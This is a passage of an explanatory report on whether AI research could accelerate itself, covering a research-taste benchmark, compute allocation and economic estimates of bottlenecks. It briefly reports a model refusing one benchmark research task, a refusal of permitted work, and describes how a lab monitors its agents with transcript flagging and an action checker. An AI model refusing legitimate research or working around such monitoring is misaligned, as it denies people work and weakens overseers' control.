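This method worked fairly well for Gundlach and colleagues. Most changes to Transformers since 2017 gave nearly parallel lines, but LSTMs gave a clearly flatter one. They extrapolated a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute, which is close to Ho and colleagues' separate estimate of 60-fold and somewhat above another estimate of 20- to 50-fold.

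The best-known failure concerns how to spend a growing training budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training data should grow just as fast as the model, a recipe known as "Chinchilla" after their model. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, and differ in efficiency only at larger sizes.

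Later work traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small models and partly to the analysis, which left out some of the parameters and used the same warm-up period for every training run. More careful thinking could have caught the errors in the analysis without any more compute. The loss was also bearable. Gundlach and colleagues put it at a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, assuming developers actually followed the 2020 recipe.

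AI researchers working only with small runs would still face other difficulties. An algorithm may look bad because nobody has found the right settings for it, and searching for good settings at every size takes a lot of compute. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training method, was worse for Transformers than another method, Adam, but the gap turned out to be very small with the right settings.

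Improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from all the changes together, but multiplying the gains they measured for each change separately gives 21.7-fold, so a lab has to test its best ideas in combination too. A method could make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers would reject it unless they measured how its effect changes with model size.

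Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about ever larger models, but extrapolating from them already works in some cases and could improve with more research. Evidence from LSTMs and Transformers suggests that small experiments can identify at least some of the large improvements. It is much less clear that they could guide several successive generations of models without an occasional large run to correct them.

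### TasteVal

Better research taste would help no matter which kind of experiment is scarce, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure this directly in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight AI research tasks such as choosing training data, training small language models and modelling human preferences. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published one unused task. The task is to choose, from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, the best 500 million for training a 33.5-million-parameter model.

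The person or model taking the test acts as the "Researcher", who describes experiments and interprets their results but never writes code. A separate AI model, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, acts as the "Coder" and implements the experiments. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total. The Researcher can see scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

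Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per model on each task.

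They measure taste as a "compute multiplier". If the best expert's final score took 40 hours of computing and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. This is a demanding standard, since the experts' single best attempt is harder to match than their average. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human attempt including pay.

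The interval is wide because multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single number. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every 3 months. The quality of the final results, regardless of speed, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models match experts much sooner than earlier ones did, but their lead over experts at the end of the 40 hours has not grown at the same pace, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean 2.3 times as much progress.

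The models mostly used conventional methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either; most of their submissions combined existing methods, and 8% modified one. The strongest humans were better at telling real improvements from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment.

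Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. For each of 1,173 experiments, they gave models a description, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the score. Guessing that the score will match the previous one gives a baseline error, and random variation sets a minimum error. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, models would close 90% of it around October 2030. Good predictions can replace some of the compute used for experiments with reasoning, but the tested experiments were about as large as the ones the model had already seen.

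Taste probably matters more at the frontier than on one chip, because each mistake wastes more compute. Going by Epoch AI's estimates of cluster size and duration, the final training run of GPT-4.5 used something like 90 million to 400 million H100-hours, at least two million times what TasteVal allows for an attempt. Taste is also harder to exercise at the frontier. In TasteVal, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so the Researcher can try an idea, see whether it worked and try another. A lab that can run ninety large experiments a year has to choose them with much less feedback, and has to judge from small runs which ideas deserve a large one. TasteVal doesn't test that judgement, or the choice of which problem to work on.

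Clear scores also help the models. In a harder version of four tasks, models didn't know how the hidden score worked and had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts had worked with clear scores.

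TasteVal measures serial computing, with one experiment at a time on one chip. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half as many chips. A larger cluster lets a lab run more experiments side by side, but it doesn't give researchers more rounds of learning from the results. Models might gain more or less from parallel experiments than people do, so it is unclear how a multiplier from one chip carries over to a large lab. Forecasts that assume it does carry over predict considerably faster progress.

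### Dividing the chips between thinking and experimenting

AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab has to decide how many chips to give them. In July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any lab spends on running AI researchers.

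OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month. But OpenAI's supply of compute had grown a lot, so the agents may not have caused much of the increase. OpenAI describes compute as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

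The best division of chips between thinking and experiments depends on σ. If AI researchers become x times as efficient and experiments still need as much compute, a lab gets the most research done by multiplying its ratio of thinking compute to experiment compute by x^(σ−1). If σ is 0.5 and AI researchers become 100 times as efficient, the ratio should fall tenfold. A lab that used 20% of its research chips for thinking would cut that to about 2.4% and have 22% more compute for experiments. If σ were 1, the division would stay the same, and if σ were 2, the lab would move nearly all its chips to thinking.

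OpenAI moved its chips towards thinking, but this isn't good evidence that σ is above 1, because in early 2026 its agents were also taking over work that people had done. That raises the agents' share of compute whatever σ is.

Moving chips in the other direction can't add many experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed their shares:

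| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If OpenAI had cancelled its final training runs and used the chips for experiments, it would have had only about 11% more compute for them. If it had also shut down ChatGPT and its other products, the total gain would have been about 50%, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running models for its own customers.

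The remaining 90% or so pays for experiments in the narrow sense, but also for generating synthetic training data and for models that the company never releases. The figures for OpenAI come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over several years.

The figures also measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug code or wait for the next run. Denain and Wu assume that even large training runs reach only 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. At full speed, the same chips would therefore provide three to seven times as much compute, so abundant AI engineers could add more experiments by reducing waste than by taking chips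 from other uses.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required its new Astra model to run only in more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class in one type of training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as you would expect if compute is scarce.

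How many chips a lab should give to thinking also depends on how much extra thinking improves the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping experiments early. Its compute multiplier rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. The interval for the multiplier runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so there may have been no improvement.

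An experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that such returns run out. METR had AI agents search for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Improvements made by people cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' costs included compute for both running experiments and running the agents themselves, so the plateau doesn't show which of the two had stopped helping.

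## Attempts to measure the elasticity in AI research

Epoch AI claimed that a software-only explosion would fizzle, using an elasticity (σ) of 0.7 that describes American factories. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure σ inside AI companies and got two estimates, one below 1 and one above.

### The estimate from American factories

The borrowed figure comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper on US manufacturing, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, which put σ between capital and labour at about 0.7 since 1970. The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 5 when σ is 0.7.

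σ is hard to measure because technology changes at the same time as prices. If wages rise and factories buy more machines, they may be replacing workers who have become expensive, or they may be buying better machines that they would have wanted anyway. In 1978, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that records over time of output, inputs and what each input adds at the margin can't separate these explanations by themselves.

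Oberfield and Raval avoid this problem by comparing plants in the same year. Wages vary across the US, but most machines cost about the same everywhere. If wages in one area are 10% higher and plants there spend 5% less on machinery per dollar of wages, they use about 5% more machinery per worker, so σ is about 0.5. High-wage areas might also have unusual technology, so as a check, Oberfield and Raval used only the wage differences predicted from climate and landscape, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Using census data on more than 180,000 plants, they estimated σ for a single plant at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

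The elasticity of substitution between machinery and labor, σ, is higher for a whole sector than for a single plant, because when wages rise, plants with a lot of machinery also win customers from plants with a lot of workers. If σ within a plant is 0.4 and a 1% price rise cuts the plant's sales by 2%, σ for the sector is about 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.56. The weight of 0.1 reflects how much American plants differ in their use of machinery. Customer switching accounts for about a third of the sector's substitution.

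It isn't obvious which of these figures suits an AI lab. A lab resembles a single plant while it works on one project, but it can also move effort from projects that need a lot of compute to projects that mostly need thought.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Publication bias inflates this average, because economists are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results, and a study with noisy data needs a large estimate to reach significance. Correcting for this bias cut the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they consider best cut it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, though they acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective.

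With equal weights, a σ of 0.9 implies a ceiling of about 500, while 0.3 implies about 1.3. A writer can therefore support almost any position on AI research by choosing an estimate from this literature.

None of these studies was about research, either. Davidson's note for Forethought objects to the narrow range of such data and points out that the workers in them became more numerous but not smarter or faster. The distinction matters for Oberfield and Raval's estimate, which measures labour by a plant's wage bill, so a worker who earns twice as much counts as two workers. This is sensible for a factory, but the resulting σ doesn't show whether one brilliant researcher is worth more than two ordinary ones when chips are scarce.

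### Four companies over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu start from the idea that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when employees become more expensive relative to compute. How much more depends on σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If the company then uses about 3 times as much compute per employee, σ is 0.5. If it uses 10 times as much, σ is 1, and if it uses 380 times as much, σ is 2.58.

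Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 company-years, though the years they list add up to 25.

Much of the paper's data is roughly estimated. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. Wages come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit, with gaps filled from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is based on rental rates for the chips the paper assumes each company was using that year.

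They estimated each company's training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for its notable models, and repeated the previous year's figure when a company released nothing major. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

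The regression compares each company with its own past and estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and experiment compute, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that is right, cognitive labour can easily replace experiment compute, and a fixed supply of compute would not cap research output.

Whitfill and Wu then replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. (They also allow for experiments smaller than the largest run, which doesn't change σ if the usable size stays proportional to that run.) They make this substitution by adding the logarithm of training compute to the regression as a control. σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers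 add nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments. That would be hard to reconcile with the median guess of the eight AI researchers that better colleagues would speed up the field sixfold.

Both estimates come from the same history, in which compute took a growing share of the companies' research budgets over the decade. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labour were complements, compute's share should have fallen as it became cheaper, so the two look like substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If the price of compute is measured by the cost of such an experiment, compute's share rose along with its price, which makes compute and labour look like complements.

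Whitfill and Wu tried several variations:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so by their own conditions it rules out an explosion. It also implies a ceiling of about 325 with equal weights, or about 30 if compute's weight is 2/3, so in practice it behaves much more like an elasticity of 1.49 than one of zero. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

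### The constant third

Assuming a constant ratio between research and training compute implies that every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so one of the two inputs never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate for near-frontier experiments "badly wrong".

It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The quantity on the left is research compute per employee. Since research compute is a third of training compute, its logarithm is

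ln(training compute) − ln 3 − ln(headcount)

Training compute is also the control on the right-hand side of the regression, so it cancels out. The coefficient on relative prices then measures only how headcount moved with wages and chip prices. A σ of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had about 0.1% more staff for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This result describes hiring and gives very little evidence about whether researchers can make do with fewer large experiments.

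Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for preferring the model with near-frontier experiments. If raw compute were the right input, they say, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ greatly. This would be somewhat persuasive if they had measured research compute separately. But their control is the research compute figure multiplied by three, so adding it would change σ even if raw compute were the right input.

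The ratio of a third is itself doubtful. Wu and Denain later gathered better evidence, and in their figures for three companies, the rest of R&D compute spending was 3.5 to 9 times the cost of final training runs. One reader of an early draft calculated that the method valued OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million a year, when OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion.

The regression absorbs an error of constant size into the constant for each company, but an error that changes over time biases the estimates. If the ratio of research compute to training compute grew in proportion to the price of labour relative to compute, both estimates would be too low by exactly 1, and the corrected estimates would be 3.58 and 0.90. If the ratio instead fell at that rate, they would be 1.58 and −1.10. A fall may be more likely, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply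 of AI compute. But it would make the estimate of σ for near-frontier experiments even more negative, and σ cannot be negative, which suggests that the regression has other problems too.

### The missing term for better algorithms

Gechert and colleagues write out the standard version of this regression, and it contains a term that Whitfill and Wu leave out:

(σ−1) · ln(efficiency of capital / efficiency of labour)

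For AI research, the efficiency of capital is how much experimenting a lab gets from each unit of compute. If better algorithms raise it, compute has become cheaper faster than chip prices show, and the companies' response looks stronger than it was. If algorithmic efficiency rose in step with the relative price of labour, the estimate of 2.58 corresponds to a true σ of about 1.8. If efficiency rose three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the true σ is about 1.4. The same corrections raise the estimate of 0.89 to 0.95 and 0.97 respectively, so in each case σ moves closer to 1 without crossing it.

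The correction would go the other way if researchers' tools had improved faster than their use of compute. The data don't show which happened, which is the problem Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez described in 1978.

Local wages are much less useful here than they were for Oberfield and Raval, who could compare thousands of plants that faced different wages at the same moment. Whitfill and Wu use local wages to predict what each company pays, reasoning that wages in a city don't directly affect how a global AI company does research. But their regression compares each company only with its own past. Wages, training runs, headcounts and algorithmic efficiency were all rising together over that period, and with four companies it is hard to separate their effects.

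The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, which is a strong assumption for firms that sometimes triple in size in a year. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its work 1.5 times and doubling its chips only 1.18 times, even though it spends more on chips than on researchers. If that guess is roughly right, spending is a poor guide to how much each input speeds up the work.

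In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive".

### Estimates of r

The returns to research effort, r, are somewhat easier to estimate than σ, because estimating r requires only growth rates. Ho and Whitfill estimate r at about 0.96 for OpenAI, using the period after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In that period, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of 2/3 on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.

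The weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute's share of the two is therefore 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and covers a broader range of research spending.

With compute fixed and σ at 1, r must be multiplied by labour's weight, which lowers it from 0.96 to 0.32. The result is about 0.40 if compute's share is 59% and about 0.23 if it is 75%.

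The growth of algorithmic efficiency is the shakiest input. Cunningham and colleagues list five estimates, some of which cover only pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Dividing each of them by the same growth in research effort gives very different values of r:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r | r after the compute correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.35 | 0.12 |
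| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Pretraining, the usual estimate | 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The estimates for all stages are probably a fairer comparison, since OpenAI used its staff and chips on all of them. Even so, r is still below 1 after the correction, and efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1.

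The correction depends on compute being a fixed input. If better algorithms let a lab run proportionally more useful experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, the uncorrected r is the relevant one. Three of the five estimates of progress give an uncorrected r within about 10% of 1 or above it.

Ho and Whitfill's higher estimates of r, from counts of published papers, cover computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges are wide enough to include values below 1. Paper counts for a single field leave out work from other fields that contributed to it. For example, the Transformer relies on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting inputs only at OpenAI has a similar flaw, since its researchers also use ideas from universities. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise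 r.

Some of their fitted models also have a λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic. They had only an average growth rate for each field rather than yearly data, which is too little to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio between them is still about right. Their prior also treats exponential growth, an r of 1, as the typical outcome. With so little data, their estimates of r may be close to 1 partly because of this prior.

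Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They avoid estimating σ by looking at how much research speeds up as models improve. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score, raises research effort by at least 15%. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025 when Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

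However, if r were 2, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the reported gain would exceed it. But labour is only part of research, so research effort probably rises less than people's productivity, and the loop may still be too weak.

### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Because the budgets are assigned at random, better algorithms, company growth and rising wages can't explain the differences. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

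Such a trial could cover a much wider range than the historical data, because a lab can make compute scarce by cutting some teams to a hundredth of their usual chips, without needing millions of researchers. With equal weights and λ at 1, those teams would work at 10% of their normal speed if σ is 1, but at about 4% if σ is 0.71. Cutting compute to a tenth would give 32% and 24%, which are much harder to tell apart when one lucky idea can decide a team's results.

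A trial could also test whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Some teams would get a hundredth of the compute that the others get, and would have to improve a model that takes a hundredth as much compute to train. These teams should progress as fast as the others if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the target model, and much more slowly if it depends on raw compute. A university could run this trial with fairly small models, though only a company with a very large cluster could test whether the result holds at the frontier.

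Trials with human researchers are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A lab can give one project a thousand times as many AI agents as another, and it can also change how capable or fast they are, which no factory study could do. TasteVal is close to this design, but it gives every researcher the same 40 hours on one chip. Running it with 4 and 400 hours as well would show whether better researchers gain more when compute is plentiful, at least on small tasks. AI agents may substitute for compute differently from people, but the agents' σ is the relevant one for an automated lab.

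Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report what shares of their research spending go to people, data, experiment compute and inference compute, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs.

The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If σ is 1, the answer for doubling both should equal the product of the other two. For example, a manager who expects 1.3 times the progress from doubling researchers and 1.4 times from doubling compute should expect 1.82 times from doubling both. A higher answer would suggest that researchers and compute are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes.

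But the differences are small. With a σ of 0.71, equal weights and a λ of 1, each doubling on its own speeds up research 1.38 times, and doubling both speeds it up 2 times, only about 5% more than 1.38 × 1.38. Few managers can guess their team's output that precisely. Asking about a loss of 99% of their chips would distinguish between values of σ much better, though most managers have never had to work with so few.

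## Data, human approval and physical steps as remaining bottlenecks

A lab with plenty of chips and AI researchers would still need data to train on, and people would still choose its projects, check the results and approve the big training runs. Outside the lab, factories and construction crews determine how fast new chips arrive. The estimates of σ from AI companies omit all of these inputs, so the evidence about them is less direct.

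### Training data

The Chinchilla recipe increases training text in proportion to model size. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so a lab that uses 4.5 times as much compute each year needs a little over twice as much text each year. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

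With a fixed stock of chips, the need for more text depends on how algorithms improve. If a new algorithm cuts the computation for each training step to a tenth, the same chips can train a model about three times as large, which needs about three times as much text. No extra text is needed if the algorithm instead lets a model learn ten times as much from each page. Economists call this second kind of improvement "data-augmenting". Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has been data-augmenting, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck, while other researchers expect a shortage of high-quality data to limit models.

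For some skills, labs no longer depend on human writing. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came this way. People would eventually run out of useful demonstrations, since they may struggle to show a superhuman system how to improve.

Training a model on graded attempts requires a quick and reliable way to grade them. Suppose a model needs 10,000 graded attempts to learn a skill. If a program grades each one in a minute, a hundred machines finish in under two hours. If each grade requires a three-month laboratory experiment, grading takes two and a half years even with a thousand experiments running at once.

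AI research is mostly near the fast end of this range, because agents can change code, run it and see whether it improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test in which each new model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

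Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Testing whether an idea helps a full-sized model can take a training run of several months, so some feedback in AI research is slow too.

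Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the possibility that only "narrow" capabilities accelerate. Models might improve quickly at optimising code and much more slowly at work where results are hard to grade. In this case, a shortage of data wouldn't stop the software loop, but the models would be less useful outside the lab. The loop would slow down if choosing good research directions turned out to be one of the skills that models learn slowly.

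### Chips, buildings and laboratories

Physical work limits a software intelligence explosion indirectly, because the stock of chips is treated as fixed on the grounds that construction is slow. Anthropic names chip fabrication, electricity grids and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits. New chips would still arrive during an explosion, but earlier orders would largely determine how fast.

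Robots might speed up the physical steps. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), they can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

An AI company might pay several times the normal wage bill to open a data centre a month sooner, so what robots can do probably matters more than price. Robots can still do little of the work in general repair jobs. Each year they become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them, and at that rate they would take about 34 years to learn half of what is left. Better AI might shorten this a lot, and Favaro and Clark think robotics could follow quickly once AI can improve itself.

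Laboratory work matters less to AI research than to the fields that would use its results. An AI lab can make its models more efficient without biology experiments, but it needs to run them, or find a partner who can, to teach a model the parts of biology that nobody has written down. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, as Favaro and Clark point out, so medical progress could stay slow even if AI research became very fast.

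### Choosing what to work on

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks but still needs human direction.

Anthropic has tried to measure how good its models are at choosing the next step in research. It found 129 moments in its researchers' coding sessions when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

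These were moments when people had chosen badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' ideas were better in only about 20% of them. If every moment belonged to one of these two groups, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat researchers overall only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. Mythos Preview therefore looks useful for second opinions but not yet able to replace researchers.

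Favaro and Clark argue that progress may not depend on great judgement. Paradigm-changing ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. They say that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and AI does everything else without taking any human time, a researcher can direct 20 times as many projects. This assumes that the twentieth project is as worthwhile as the first and that the lab has the chips for all of them. Anthropic already has far more ideas than it can pursue, which suggests that choosing well between them will become more valuable.

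### Reading what the agents produce

AI agents write much faster than people read. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours to review eight times as much, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

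A lab can also let AI do the reviewing. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. People had let all of these bugs through, so AI review can catch bugs that human review doesn't. The test doesn't show how many of the bugs that people do catch the AI would miss, and a lab would need to know this before it stopped using human reviewers.

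Alternatively, people can check a smaller part of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in September, describes how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. Another system checks actions before the agents take them. In August it blocked over 20,000 actions, about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

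Human review doesn't have to slow a lab down in proportion to the amount of AI work. The lab can keep its speed by reviewing a smaller share of that work, but this raises the risk that one bad step spoils the whole result, as in O-ring production. Review becomes a hard limit only where the lab or a regulator requires a person to check everything.

### What the company figures measure

Anthropic has published more about its own automation than any other lab, mainly in *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), by Favaro and Peter Wright. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers at many organisations between February and April 2026, and later studied Anthropic from the inside. The figures differ a lot because they measure different things.

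| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of the code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 |
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI leads while people only supervise, August 2026 |
| 4 times | Median estimate by 130 Anthropic research staff of their output with AI compared with no AI, March 2026 |
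| 3 times | Median estimate by 349 technical workers of how much faster AI makes them |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Median estimates by the same workers of how much more valuable AI makes their work |
| About 2 times | Pace at which Anthropic's models improved by October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

The 26% is the closest thing to a measurement of the automated share, α. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and messages into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. No kind of work had reached level 5, while over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The share that AI led had grown rapidly from 1% in March, but these ratings came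 from a model grading work done by AI.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the bottleneck argument implies only a modest gain from that much automation. If AI did that share of the work at unlimited speed and the freed staff moved to the remaining tasks, research effort would rise to about 1.8 times its current level with σ at 0.5. If nobody moved, it would rise to about 1.35 times. Any further gain has to come from the tasks that people and AI share.

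Lines of code are a less useful measure of research. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years saved overstates the gain, because nobody had thought the job was worth close to four years of a person's time.

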